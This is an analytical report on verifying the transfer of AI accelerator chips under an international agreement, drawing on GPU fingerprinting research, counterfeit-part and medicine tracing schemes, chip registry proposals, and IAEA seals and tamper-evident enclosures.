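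Each chip that reaches facility B has a declared identity, so inspectors compare its fingerprint with one record. If police seized an H100 with no label, inspectors would have to compare its fingerprint with every record in the register. A fingerprint good enough to confirm a declared identity can still be useless for searching the whole register.

Suppose two different chips wrongly match once in a million comparisons. A substitute checked against the record of the chip it replaced would then pass once in a million times. Identifying a seized chip by searching a register of a million enrolled chips requires a million comparisons, so each search would produce about one false match on average, with a 63% chance of at least one. If the seized chip had never been enrolled, the false match might be the only match and could lead investigators to suspect a diversion from a site that had lost nothing.

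The H200 experiment is too small to show an error rate anywhere near that low. Its 24 GPUs form 276 pairs. Even if those pairs were independent and none falsely matched, the true rate could still be about 1%, by the usual rule of dividing three by the number of trials. At that rate, searching a million records would produce about 10,000 false matches. The pairs are also not independent, since each GPU appears in 23 of them. Showing a rate below one in a million would take about three million pairs without an error, or roughly 2,450 GPUs, even if the pairs are treated as independent.

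For one-to-one checks, a 1% false-accept rate might be acceptable. If a host swapped all eight H100s in one server, each replacement would have a 1% chance of passing, and if the errors were independent, there would be practically no chance of all eight passing. False alarms would be more of a nuisance. If 1.2% of genuine chips failed a single run, as in the H200 test, an untouched shipment of 1,000 chips would set off 12 alarms. Paired runs should reduce that number, but the confidence interval still allows for 15.

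The field test by Laor and colleagues shows how hard it can be to identify one device among many by its fingerprint. They collected fingerprints from 2,550 volunteers' devices over seven months. With only one earlier collection per device to compare against, their best guess was right 5.4% of the time, which is about a hundred times better than chance but too unreliable to use as evidence against anyone. The volunteers' computers were busy with other work and their software kept changing, which probably lowered the accuracy.

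Inspectors could narrow a search with sales records or the chip's model, then use a second challenge to test the remaining candidates. If each challenge had an error rate of one in a million and the errors were independent, the combined rate would be one in a trillion. However, two chips that respond similarly to one challenge may also respond similarly to the next, so inspectors would have to measure how often this happens before relying on the combined rate.

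### A chip that nobody enrolled at the factory

Tee and Happel propose fingerprinting chips before they are sold. H100s already in data centres are past that point, but inspectors can enrol them at site A. A match at facility B then shows that the chip is the one they enrolled at A, which is all that this part of the journey requires. The match gives no information about the chip's history before enrolment, so a chip that the host had already altered would still match. A valid device certificate would at least link the chip to NVIDIA.

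Late enrolment also limits the choice of fingerprint to what existing hardware allows. Li and Merchant surveyed 37 PUF designs that use only software and ordinary components, and found no demonstration of a PUF based on processor timing errors on an unmodified commercial processor. Memory start-up patterns are not promising for GPUs either. When Van Aubel and colleagues installed newer NVIDIA drivers, large parts of the memory came up already cleared, and on a newer NVIDIA card they could not read the start-up pattern at all. Clearing memory stops one user's data from leaking to the next, but it also erases the fingerprint. Inspectors would need NVIDIA to provide access, so they would again be relying on the maker. The race and delay methods avoid this problem because they run as ordinary GPU programs.

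Whoever controls the operating system or driver can interfere with any of these methods. Li and Merchant list replaying old responses, changing the chip's timing or voltage, and modifying the enrolment data. Inspectors would therefore want to start the server from their own drive, as they would when checking reported serial numbers, and log the session.

### Heat and age

Researchers have measured fairly well how heat and age affect memory start-up PUFs. In *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems*, Zeinzinger, Langer and colleagues (2026) enrolled 28 boards of two types at 25 °C and read them again at 10 °C and 50 °C. On the worse type, the average distance from the enrolled fingerprint rose from 4.2% at 25 °C to 7.7% at 50 °C, and the highest single reading was 11.4%. The distance depended on how far the temperature had moved since enrolment, not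 on the temperature itself. Inspectors who receive servers from a cold truck should therefore let them reach their enrolment temperature before reading the fingerprints.

Ageing has a smaller effect. Wang and colleagues switched 16 boards on and off about 11 million times each over two years. The average distance from the first reading grew from 2.49% to 2.97%, while the distance between boards stayed near 47%. *Detecting Recycled Commodity SoCs* (2017) similarly reports that only a small fraction of responses were sensitive to ageing in three boards aged in an 80 °C oven.

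Neither effect comes close to making one board look like another, so a moderate threshold would allow for both when fingerprints are compared directly. Keys derived from a fingerprint tolerate less change. In *SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function using Lightweight Hamming-Code Fuzzy Extractor* (2025), five hours of continuous operation could flip two bits under one method of choosing stable cells, but the error-correcting code could repair only one.

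These boards use small microcontrollers, so their results may not apply to the timing of an H100. Laor and colleagues saw no effect of temperature on their GPU fingerprints, but tested only between 26.4 °C and 37 °C. Alpay and Başaran found that load changed the finer detail of each core's delay but not its average. A classifier trained on an idle L40 to recognise individual cores was right only 8.5% of the time on a busy one, and retraining it on the busy chip brought this back to 91.4%. Enrolling each chip both idle and busy would guard against this drop. A 48-hour journey with the power off should hardly age the silicon, so inspectors need to test the effects of temperature and the restart before they rely on the method. Years of storage or monitored use at facility B would need a separate test for ageing.

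### A chip that no longer powers up

If an H100 arrives dead, inspectors cannot get a signed answer, a start-up pattern or a timing measurement from it. A cheat could therefore keep a working H100 and hand over a broken one bought elsewhere, with a copied label.

Only passive features, which an instrument can read without powering the chip, can expose the exchange. Candidates include the microscopic texture of the package or circuit board and the pattern of tiny voids in the solder, which is visible in an X-ray. Inspectors must record these features while the chip is still at site A, so that they have something to compare a dead chip against. They would have to record all 1,000 chips, because nobody knows beforehand which one will fail.

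The circuit board is the easiest surface to photograph with the heat sink in place, but a matching photo would not show that the original die is still on the board. An X-ray of the solder between the die and its package would be better evidence, but it requires bulky equipment, and the host or NVIDIA may object to an image of the chip's internal structure. The GPU experiments above did not test passive features, so the error rates of those features for H100s still need to be measured.

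Damage can also stop a passive fingerprint from matching. When Pappu drilled a hole one millimetre deep in an epoxy tag, the distance from its enrolled reading rose to 46%, beyond the 41% crossover, so the tag no longer matched. This sensitivity helps detect interference, but a chip crushed in a road accident could also fail the check. Inspectors would do well to enrol several separate areas, so that some are likely to survive.

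Attaching an optical tag like Pappu's to each module would avoid the need to find a natural feature to fingerprint. A laser could read the tag whether or not the chip worked. But the fingerprint comes from the tag's epoxy, so it identifies the H100 only if nobody can move the tag to another module without leaving a trace.

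## What electronics and medicine tracing schemes show

A fingerprint is a form of authentication, which is a test of the item itself. A good fingerprint can show that the H100 in front of an inspector is the one enrolled at site A, but not where the chip has been since or whether others are missing. To learn those things, the inspector needs traceability, the ability to follow an item's recorded history from its maker through everyone who has held it.

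Neither records nor tests work well alone. A host can keep a complete and accurate history of an H100 and present a fake with it, because nothing in a delivery note ties it to a particular chip. Inspectors, meanwhile, can only test the chips they are shown. If facility B presents 992 genuine H100s, all 992 will pass, and only a record that 1,000 left site A reveals that eight are missing.

Weapons makers and drug companies have lived with both problems for more than a decade.

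### Counterfeit parts in American weapons

In 2011 the US Senate Armed Services Committee asked large defence contractors and some of their testing companies for cases of suspected counterfeit parts over a two-year period. They reported 1,800 cases covering about a million parts, according to the committee's *The Committee's Investigation into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense* (2012). The committee counted both outright fakes and used parts sold as new. Counterfeiters typically stripped old parts from electronic waste, sanded off the markings, recoated the surface and printed new markings.

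Investigators traced about 100 of the cases back through the supply chain, and more than 70% of those led to China. Nextgov's *More than a million fake parts suspected in defense supply system* (2012) reported this as 70% of the parts, a much broader claim than 100 traced cases can support. The 1,800 cases include only those that companies had noticed and reported, so they don't show the rate of counterfeiting.

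One of the traced cases involved transistors in night-vision units for a Navy helicopter. A company in Shenzhen sold them to a British distributor, which sold them to a Californian one, which sold them to a company in Massachusetts. That company sent them to a recycler as scrap. The recycler resold them as new because they seemed to be in original packaging. They then reached the defence contractor Raytheon through a subcontractor in Texas. Purchase records let investigators rebuild the whole chain afterwards, but Raytheon learned of the problem only when the committee told it.

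L-3 Communications, another contractor, identified a counterfeit by testing but did not have enough history on its other parts. After a part failed on an aircraft in November 2010, the company found that a memory chip was counterfeit. By then it had installed such chips in more than 500 display units. The Shenzhen supplier had sold L-3's divisions more than 28,000 parts in all. At least 14,000 were suspect, and a year later neither the committee nor L-3 knew whether the rest were genuine. L-3 had not yet determined which military systems they might be in.

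A part that worked when switched on could also be counterfeit. The chipmaker Xilinx told the committee that counterfeits of its devices might work at first, but that nobody could predict how long they would last. Raytheon's head of supply chain operations complained that counterfeiters found ways around each new test.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, set up a fictitious company to buy electronic parts for its report *DOD Supply Chain* (2012). The company joined two online trading platforms and asked for quotes. Of the 396 vendors that replied, 334 were in China and 25 in the United States. GAO bought 16 parts, and none was legitimate.

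- For 12 of them, GAO had asked for real part numbers, either of rare and obsolete parts or with a manufacturing date later than the last one the maker produced. An independent laboratory found all 12 to be suspect counterfeits, using methods that ranged from electron microscopes to X-rays.
- For the other four, GAO had invented the part numbers. Vendors supplied them anyway.

GAO chose among the lowest offers and warned that its sample can't show how common counterfeiting is. The purchases are more useful for showing which checks catch which fakes. GAO did not send the four parts with invented numbers to the laboratory, because looking up the numbers was enough. The makers' production records exposed the impossible dates. Detecting a real part number on the wrong part required a physical examination. The same would be true of the H100s. NVIDIA's records would expose a serial number it never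 issued, but not a genuine number copied onto another board.

### What the Pentagon tried

Congress responded quickly with a law, signed by President Obama in December 2011, that required the Pentagon to develop practices for tracing and testing parts, as Nextgov reported. The procurement rules that followed require contractors to buy electronic parts from the original maker or its authorised sellers where they can. If contractors can't trace a part to its maker, they are responsible for inspecting and testing it.

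The rules are still in force and still mostly concern paperwork. The *DLAD Procurement Notes* (2026), from the Pentagon's Defense Logistics Agency, require documents that name the manufacturing source and every intermediary up to government acceptance. Date codes, lot codes or serial numbers are required only "when available", much like the identifiers in the MIRI draft's chip register. A lot code can cover thousands of parts, so an inspector couldn't use it to tell one H100 from another, though it is good enough for a recall.

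Two industry standards from SAE International, an engineering body, deal with counterfeit parts, and both remain in use. AS5553 sets out how companies should avoid, detect and dispose of them, and GAO used it in a 2016 report to rank the Pentagon's sources of supply by risk. AS6171 covers the tests, from visual inspection and X-rays to opening the package, with more testing for riskier parts. These standards would help an inspector spot a relabelled old processor, but opening a package usually ruins the part, and no test for counterfeits can detect that one genuine H100 has been swapped for another.

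DNA marking was meant to give parts an identity that is hard to copy. From November 2012, the Defense Logistics Agency required suppliers to mark military microcircuits with plant DNA that a single company developed and sold (Defense Logistics Agency, 2016). Aerospace Manufacturing and Design (2014) reported that this deterred counterfeiters but made deliveries slower and more expensive. In December 2014, the agency stopped asking suppliers to mark the parts and moved the work to its own laboratory in Columbus, Ohio, according to Circuits Assembly's *US DLA to Centralize DNA Marking of Components*.

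That move changed what a mark could prove. A mark that the agency applies after buying a part shows that the part passed through the agency's laboratory and under which contract, but not that it was genuine on arrival. The laboratory has to test for that separately. Likewise, a tag that inspectors applied at site A would show that a chip had been there, but the inspectors would need a separate test to establish that it was genuine.

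Applied DNA Sciences, the company behind the marks, left the DNA authentication business in February 2025. SecuringIndustry's *Applied DNA abandons DNA authentication business* reports that sales never took off, partly because customers needed dedicated readers when rival tags worked with a smartphone. In April 2026 the Defense Logistics Agency asked industry for new or alternative ways to trace microcircuits once they are out of their packaging, with replies due by 22 May (*Microcircuit Traceability & Counterfeit Mitigation*, 2026). The request was market research and did not commit the agency to anything. A chip agreement might have to run for decades, so it would be unwise to base it on a tag that one small company makes.

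The most ambitious response came from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Its SHIELD programme, described in *Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense*, set out to put a second, tiny chip inside the package of each part. This "dielet" is a tenth of a millimetre square. An external probe powers it and connects it to a server, which checks its encrypted reply. Unpowered sensors on the dielet record attempts to image the part or open its package, and the dielet is designed to break if someone tries to move it. An official quoted by AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, put the cost at less than a penny, compared with 25 cents or more for existing security devices.

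In principle, a dielet would solve two problems that the H100 leaves open. A reader could identify a dead chip, because the dielet doesn't need the chip's own power, and the tag would be hard to transfer. But a manufacturer has to insert the dielet when it packages the chip, so H100s already in data centres can't have one. DARPA now lists the programme as complete and no longer maintains its page. The third phase was meant to demonstrate the idea in an electronics supply chain, which falls far short of putting a dielet in every commercial processor.

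### A unique code on every pack of medicine

Medicine tracing has gone much further, because the law made it compulsory. The US Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 and the European Union's Falsified Medicines Directive of 2011 both require serialization, which gives each pack of most prescription medicines its own number. Together, the two systems include the following steps.

1. **Coding.** The manufacturer prints a square bar code on each pack, containing a product code, a serial number, the batch and the expiry date. EU rules require serial numbers that a forger would have less than a one in 10,000 chance of guessing.
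2. **Enrolment.** The manufacturer records the codes it has issued. In the EU it uploads them to a central hub, which passes them to national databases.
3. **Change of owner.** In the United States, the seller sends the buyer an electronic record that identifies the packs and the parties to the sale. The buyer keeps it for six years.
4. **Verification.** Someone scans a pack and asks whether the manufacturer issued that code and whether it is still active.
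5. **Retirement.** In the EU, the pharmacist scans the pack when dispensing it and the database marks the code as used. If another pack with the same code turns up, the system raises an alert.

The American system concentrates on the third step and the European system on the last two.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Where the records are | With each company | In linked national databases |
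| Sales between companies | Both sides record every change of owner | The system does not follow every sale |
| Routine check | When a pack is suspect or a customer returns it for resale | When a pharmacy dispenses it, and at wholesalers for riskier sources |
| Retirement of the code at dispensing | Not required | Required |
| Tamper-evident pack | Not part of the tracing law | Required |

An American investigator can therefore ask who held a pack and when. A European pharmacist can check at the counter whether anyone has already used a pack's code, but can't necessarily find out which wholesalers handled it. A chip agreement would need both abilities, because inspectors want to know a chip's route and whether two sites are presenting the same chip.

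Retiring a code once it has been scanned does not always expose a forgery, though. When a forger copies a genuine code, the first pack scanned passes and the second raises an alert, even if the second is the real one. If the real pack never reaches a European pharmacy, there is no alert. The same applies to chip smuggling, because a host that copied the serial numbers of diverted H100s onto replicas would make sure nobody scanned the originals again.

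Both systems took years to work. The American deadline for electronic tracing of individual packs was November 2023. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) delayed enforcement for a year because it was worried about interrupting the supply of medicines, and then granted exemptions that ended in stages. Manufacturers had until May 2025, wholesalers until August 2025 and larger pharmacies until November 2025. The smallest pharmacies had until 27 November 2026, thirteen years after the Act became law.

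The EU system started in most member states on 9 February 2019, and false alerts followed. Some manufacturers had put packs on the market without uploading their codes. Some pharmacy scanners garbled capital letters or read the code with the wrong keyboard setting, and some pharmacists scanned the same pack twice. Many countries let pharmacists dispense a pack despite an alert while companies fixed these faults. The rules also allow a pharmacy to reactivate a code within ten days of retiring it, under set conditions.

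Chip inspectors should expect similar trouble. Even if just one scan in 1,000 raised a false alert, a register of a million chips that hosts updated every 90 days would produce about 4,000 false alerts a year. If cheating is rare, nearly all alerts will be mistakes, and inspectors who get used to explaining them away may dismiss a real one.

### Standards for tracing single chips

Semiconductor companies already have a standard for numbering individual devices. SEMI, the industry's trade association, published its *Specification for Single Device Traceability for the Supply Chain* (T23) in 2019 and revised it in 2020. The standard sets minimum requirements for a device identifier that lasts from manufacturing and testing to use in a finished product. The identifier can be electronic or a code on the package, and the standard covers both single chips and assemblies of several chips. Its stated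 purpose is to let companies analyse faults and performance, not to detect smuggling.

Two later standards cover how records are shared. SEMI (2024) published T25 to help against counterfeits. It specifies a blockchain, a ledger shared by several parties so that none can secretly change an old entry, for devices that have left the factory. T26, which SEMI (2025) introduced the following September, extends shared ledgers to the wider electronics supply chain. Such a ledger would stop a host from changing its declaration after a server disappeared, but it would also preserve a declaration that was false when the host made it.

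Companies may not exchange tracing data even when a standard exists. Lightman, Amberiadis and Rekhi (2026), in *Semiconductor Supply Chain & Traceability Effort at NIST*, report on a workshop that NIST, the US standards agency, held in January 2026 with chipmakers, cloud companies, carmakers and government departments. Participants agreed that no company could solve traceability alone, but they didn't agree on who should pay. Few wanted to give up their internal systems for a universal one, and many worried about exposing proprietary data. One group aimed to agree within six months on the minimum data for a tracing record, with a trial to follow. NIST planned to start on a prototype and probably to hold another workshop in spring 2027.

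The industry has a way to number a chip, but as of 2026 it was still discussing what a chip's shared record should include.

### Proposals for an AI chip registry

AI chips should be easier to register than chips in general, because there are far fewer of them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, cites an estimate that roughly one in 400,000 chips is a state-of-the-art AI chip. He proposes that the United States and its allies track each of these AI chips from fabrication to destruction, and thinks a registry could begin with reports from only six companies: NVIDIA, its manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. In a second phase, a paper trail would show who was responsible for each chip at any time. If a chip went missing, its last recorded holder would be accountable for it, so every company in the chain would have a reason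 to check its customers. Random audits would test the registry.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) similarly proposes registering chips at the point of manufacture and keeping a central database of owners, transfers, locations and declared uses. It treats scale as a more serious problem, since factories make millions of AI chips a year and the chips are easy to carry. It warns that the system could become merely symbolic without routine and credible verification. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates a registry as near-term, meaning it needs engineering work but no fundamental research.

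According to CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from an American think tank, neither exporters nor US officials had a reliable way of knowing who held AI chips after export. The paper describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, bought 2,400 chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. An inspector who visited before the move would have seen real chips in the declared place, and the chips' recorded history and a hardware test could both have been sound that day. A registry helps in such a case only if someone keeps checking it against the hardware.

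*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that a single body know each chip's intended location even as the chip changes hands. That body could be the US export control agency, the chip designers or a trusted third party. Otherwise responsibility for checking a chip's location would pass from owner to owner, and a single smuggler among them could divert the chip undetected.

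Congress may soon require something similar for exports. In November 2026 it was considering whether to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the act would accept facility inspections, statements by companies or location signals from the chips. The text that a House committee passed in March calls for "periodic" audits or inventories. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), by a blogger with no legal training, makes the fair point that these need not be random or at short notice, so a company could prepare for them.

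### When the state may be the cheat

These schemes rely on most participants being honest and on a government punishing the rest. A drug manufacturer wants its codes in the database because fakes compete with its products, and a pharmacist who ignores the rules can lose a licence. Under a treaty, the government that runs the registry and licenses the companies may itself be hiding chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) starts from the assumption that a government may cheat. For example, it says a state could defeat customs data by making chips at home or using older ones, so that no import record exists.

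Investigators for the Senate inquiry could trace suspect parts through Texas, California and Britain because companies there answered their questions. The tracing stopped in Shenzhen. Chinese officials refused the committee's staff entry to the mainland, and an embassy official warned that an unfavourable report could damage relations between the two countries. Beijing was not accused of making the fakes, but its refusal to help was enough to end the tracing.

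The analogy therefore fails on enforcement, and also on enrolment. A medicine database is only as reliable as the data manufacturers upload, and a host state that wrote its own entries could leave out 200 H100s from the start. Inspectors would need to enrol the chips themselves and obtain sales and production records from outside the host's control.

Defenders of the analogy can reply that a treaty would still need much of what these industries have built. T23 provides a way to number devices, and the medicine systems provide working formats for reporting a sale, a query or a retired code. Negotiators who borrowed them could spend their time on access and inspection instead. When each event is recorded as it happens, a cheat also has to settle on a story early and keep it consistent across several companies, some of them abroad.

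I find this reply persuasive for numbering and formats, but less so for error rates.

Medicine scans show how often honest people make mistakes, which helps set a threshold for investigation. But neither these scans, the Senate's cases, nor GAO's 16 purchases can show how often a determined state would get away with a false entry.

The EU's rule on medicine packaging may be the most useful precedent for the trucks. A code on a medicine box identifies the tablets inside only if nobody has opened the box, so the EU requires tamper-evident packaging as well as a serial number. The 125 server cartons would need the same protection, but against opponents with far better tools than medicine forgers have.

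## Seals and enclosures that show whether something was opened

A seal on a server carton would let an inspector at facility B see whether anyone had opened the carton since it left site A. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has used seals this way since the 1960s. Wagman's *Small device, big effect* explains that an inspector can seal a container or the hatch of a room with a coin-sized device and return years later to check whether anyone opened it.

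### Tags, seals, enclosures and locks

A tag identifies an item. *Chain of Custody, Tags, Seals & Tamper-Indicating Enclosures*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, counts both applied marks and natural features as tags, and gives a bar code as the simplest kind. A seal is a device that leaves a permanent and unambiguous record of any access, even if it doesn't stop the intruder. A seal also has to be a tag, because otherwise the party holding the item could cut the seal and replace it with one that looked the same.

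Most seals cover only the lid or door of an enclosure, not its walls or floor. *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, A Current Survey* (Smartt and Gastelum, 2015) points out that a seal over a hasp gives no evidence if someone drills through the side. A tamper-indicating enclosure is supposed to reveal that kind of entry.

A tamper-evident box shows signs of interference that an inspector can find. A tamper-resistant box is hard to get into, like a steel crate with a good padlock. A tamper-responding box detects an attack and reacts, for example by erasing the data inside or disabling the device.

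A lock is tamper-resistant, but it does not show whether someone opened the crate. The host owns the crates and probably has the key, so it could open a padlock, take out a server and lock the crate again, and the inspector would find the same closed padlock. Anyone can cut a wire seal in a second, but they cannot restore it. The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment*, a 2011 handbook, states that the agency's seals offer no physical protection.

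Custody depends on tamper evidence, but the trucks should also have locks, because a seal doesn't stop a thief who doesn't mind the theft being discovered. Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) reports that nearly 70% of thefts of nuclear and other radioactive material over the past decade happened in transit. Strong crates also make the seals more effective, because a host that needs three hours to get into each crate has less of the 48 hours left for anything else.

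A box that disabled its contents when it detected tampering would be a poor choice for this journey, because one false trigger could ruin $250,000 worth of H100s and leave inspectors with chips that cannot sign a challenge. It is much cheaper to have the seal destroy its own secrets, as the IAEA's electronic seal does.

### How the IAEA's seals work

The metal cap seal is a copper and brass capsule that closes over the ends of a wire. According to Richter, in *Containment and Surveillance*, it began as a US Internal Revenue Service seal, and the IAEA was using it by the autumn of 1966. Brookhaven National Laboratory later added solder to make it harder to tamper with.

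1. Before the seal goes out, staff scratch the inside of the cap and smear solder on it, then photograph the random marks.
2. At the site, the inspector threads the wire through the container's closure, puts its ends in the base and snaps on the cap, which hides the marks.
3. On a later visit, the inspector examines the wire and the container, cuts the wire and takes the seal back to IAEA headquarters in Vienna.
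4. Staff there open the cap and compare the marks with the photograph.

The materials cost perhaps a dollar. Checking the seals costs far more, because it takes about two staff, who handle each seal and look for anything odd. Heidi Smartt of Sandia National Laboratories, an American government laboratory, told Nuclear Engineering International that this judgement is "relatively subjective". Checking is also slow, so if inspectors used metal caps on the shipment, facility B would have to store the servers unopened until the check was finished, or unpack them before anyone knew whether the seals were genuine.

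Inspectors can check the COBRA seal on the spot. Its loop is made of many plastic optical fibres instead of a wire, and the seal body grips the fibre ends in a random pattern. An inspector shines light into the loop, photographs the magnified ends and compares the picture with one taken at installation. The photograph also shows reflective metal particles scattered randomly in the seal body. Copying the seal would mean reproducing both patterns, and Pappu's epoxy tags are hard to copy for a similar reason. A COBRA seal costs about $100.

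The electronic optical seal sends a pulse of laser light round a glass fibre about eight times a second and logs the date, time and duration of every opening. Switches and a foil of fine wires protect the housing. If someone opens or drills into the housing, the seal erases the keys that it uses to authenticate and encrypt its data. An emergency battery that lasts about ten years ensures there is enough power to erase them. This tamper-responding seal can close a crate that is not itself tamper-responding.

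For trucks, the main advantage of an electronic seal would be its log. A cut wire shows only that someone opened a crate during the journey, but if the log recorded an opening at 3:10 a.m. on the second night, inspectors would know which stop to investigate. Electronic seals can cost a few thousand dollars each, but they are reusable.

The IAEA is replacing both its oldest and its most complex seals. The field verifiable passive seal, which has no battery or electronics, is replacing the metal cap. Inspectors attach this aluminium and polycarbonate seal without tools. A special reader takes three reference photographs of the pattern etched on it, and the inspector takes new ones on the next visit to compare. According to the IAEA, the reader also records who attached and checked each seal, and when and where they did so. *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* (Enders,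 Baird and colleagues, 2021) describes the design as a balance between cost, security and ease of use.

The metal cap seal was still in use in August 2025. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes its replacement as gradual. The report adds that a new electronic seal had begun to replace the older one and was in use at eight facilities in four states.

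Adhesive tape seals would be the easiest to put on a carton, but the IAEA limits its own to uses of 24 hours or less, which is enough for half the journey.

The IAEA verified 26,000 seals in 2023. Wagman reports over 17,000 for 2021 but counts only passive seals, so the two figures cannot be used to measure growth. Both count checks made in a year, and some seals stay in place longer than that. Smartt estimates that the agency uses about 18,000 seals a year. An agreement that moved a million chips with one seal per eight-chip server would need 125,000 seals, nearly five times as many as the IAEA verified in 2023.

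### The rest of the box

Inspectors also have to examine a container's walls. For metal containers, the IAEA has a laser mapping system that scans part of the surface and builds a three-dimensional image of its cracks, pits, corrosion and dents. Software compares this with an earlier image to check whether someone has cut the container open and welded it shut again. In 2024 inspectors used the system on casks of spent nuclear fuel in Canada.

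Tampering is hard to detect on a cardboard server carton because the carton collects new dents every time someone moves it. Someone could also cut open the bottom and glue it shut again. The cartons would therefore have to travel inside harder containers, ideally crates that belong to the inspectors. Smartt and Gastelum note that inspectors can customise their own enclosures, whereas a facility may not let them coat or modify its containers.

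Their survey includes several materials that could suit a crate or a server:

- **Anodised aluminium** has a thin oxide layer that looks different from the metal below, so a cut or a drill hole should show.
- **Patterned shrink wrap** goes round the item in several layers of printed film. Heat tightens the film, and inspectors photograph the resulting pattern for later comparison.
- **Conductive fabric** changes its electrical resistance if someone pierces it. It needs power, and the design in the survey was only a concept.
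- **A light sensor** inside a dark crate can register an opening, provided that nobody can reset it or alter its record.

Sandia has since made a prototype that turns dark brown where damage lets air in. Its developers told Nuclear Engineering International that the stain can appear within an hour and is very easy to see within 24. Damage done just before arrival might not show at first, so inspectors at facility B would benefit from looking again the next day.

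The IAEA ships laboratory samples without a separate seal, in a plastic container with a random swirl moulded into it. The laboratory must cut the container open. A chip crate that had to be cut open would be simple to check, but expensive to replace after every journey.

### What an intact seal proves

Suppose inspectors seal a crate at site A and find the seal intact at site B. The conclusion that nobody opened the crate in between depends on four assumptions, any of which can be wrong even when the seal looks perfect.

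An intact seal is useful evidence only if it is the original, because a good copy would also look intact. The random marks are meant to make copying hard, but they are useful only if the inspectors recorded them when they applied the seal and kept the record where the host could not change it. Otherwise the host could alter the reference picture to match the copy.

A seal must be applied correctly, because even an undamaged seal on a slack wire may let the lid open far enough for someone to remove something. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (2017) discusses who should apply and remove seals in a case similar to a chip shipment. Once Sweden's underground repository opens, sealed casks of spent nuclear fuel will leave an encapsulation plant about once a day for decades, and someone at the repository will have to check and remove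 each seal. IAEA practice allows the operator's staff to apply seals or remove them, but not both, so inspectors would have to be permanently present at one of the two sites.

Under the same rule, the host could seal the crates at site A as long as inspectors checked them at B. This would save little, because inspectors must be at A anyway to enrol the chips. If they left before the host closed the lids, the seals would show only that the crates still held whatever the host had put in them.

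A seal can show that a container was opened only if there is no way in that bypasses the seal. The IAEA handbook treats the container, the wire or fibre, and the seal as one system, and requires inspectors to examine all three. On a crate, they would check the hinges and the floor as well as the lid.

Checking a seal depends on a competent and honest inspector, since an inspector can miss a mark when tired or ignore it when bribed. Photographs help with both problems because a second person can check them later, perhaps in another country. If a digital reader is used, it must also be trustworthy, which depends on who supplied it.

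If each of the four assumptions independently had a 95% chance of holding, all four would hold about 81% of the time. Buying a better seal makes only the first much more likely to hold.

Even when all four hold, an intact seal shows only that the contents of the crate haven't changed since it was closed. If inspectors didn't test the servers before then, the crate could contain non-working replicas instead of H100s.

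Independent testers have defeated many types of seal. In *Tamper-indicating seals for nuclear disarmament and hazardous waste management*, Johnston (2001) judged that most seals of the time were highly vulnerable to simple and rapid attacks, but added that better seals, or better use of existing ones, could change this. The IAEA now has an independent body look for weaknesses in every seal it authorises.

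A first improvement would be to use more than one type of seal on a crate. If a crate carried both a COBRA seal and an electronic seal, the host would have to defeat the COBRA seal's random pattern and the electronic seal's running log during the same stop. Two seals of the same type would add less protection, since a team that had learned to defeat one could probably defeat the other.

Inspections should also be hard to predict. The host knows the date of a transfer it announces, but it need not know which seals to expect. Inspectors could bring several types, choose among them on the morning of departure, and then check the load at an unannounced time and place.

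Finally, specialists can examine the seals away from the site, with better instruments than an inspector can carry and without the host's staff watching. The new passive seal makes this less necessary, but it would still be worthwhile when the suspect is a state. The seals would be easy to transport, since those from the whole shipment would fit in a briefcase. The inspectors could provisionally accept the servers at facility B based on the photographs, then confirm the result after the laboratory examination.

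### Sealing the accelerator, the server, the crate or the truck

Inspectors could seal every accelerator or only the trucks. The comparison below assumes that each crate holds five servers, the load fills two trucks, and one inspector needs three minutes to apply or check a seal and log the result.

| What inspectors seal | Number of seals | Time at each end | What one broken seal puts in doubt |
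|---|---|---|---|
| Each accelerator | 1,000 | 50 hours | 1 chip, worth about $31,000 |
| Each server | 125 | 6¼ hours | 8 chips, about $250,000 |
| Each crate | 25 | 75 minutes | 40 chips, about $1.2 million |
| Each truck | 2 | 6 minutes | About 500 chips, about $15.5 million |

Sealing each of the 1,000 accelerators would take longer than the journey, not counting the time to open the 125 servers. Inspectors would also have to find a place for a seal on a module under a heat sink. Electronic seals at $3,000 each would cost about a tenth as much as the load. The storage drives would still be unprotected, so a host could swap them without touching a seal.

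A seal on each server covers more, but a server has many openings. The accelerators come out in their own shuttle, and on many models the drives slide out of the front. A single seal on the lid would miss both. Wrapping the whole server in patterned film would cover every opening. The film doesn't need to let air through, because the server should be switched off, and anyone connecting a power cable would have to break the film.

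The truck is the quickest to seal, and the IAEA has sealed whole vehicles after inspecting them. But a truck body has a large surface to examine, and there are many ordinary reasons to open it. If a truck carrying 500 chips broke down, the carrier would have to move them to another vehicle, breaking the only seal on them.

Crates look like the best main layer to seal for this load, with a seal on each truck as well. That makes 27 seals and 81 minutes of work at each end. If a truck seal broke but the crate seals behind it were intact, inspectors would have much less reason to worry. Twenty-five electronic seals would cost about $75,000, or 0.25% of the load's value, and inspectors could reuse them. To protect against a state, wrapping the servers inside the crates would add a third layer and take another six hours. If thieves were the only worry, locks and truck seals might be enough.

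Inspectors could save time by linking the electronic seals on separate crates. The IAEA's design allows up to 32 seals in a chain, so an inspector could read all 25 crate seals through one connection if the crates stood close together. This is better than running a single loop through every crate on a truck, which is possible because the seal's fibre can be more than a kilometre long. The log would then record that someone had opened the loop but not which crate they had entered, so inspectors would have to treat all 500 chips as suspect.

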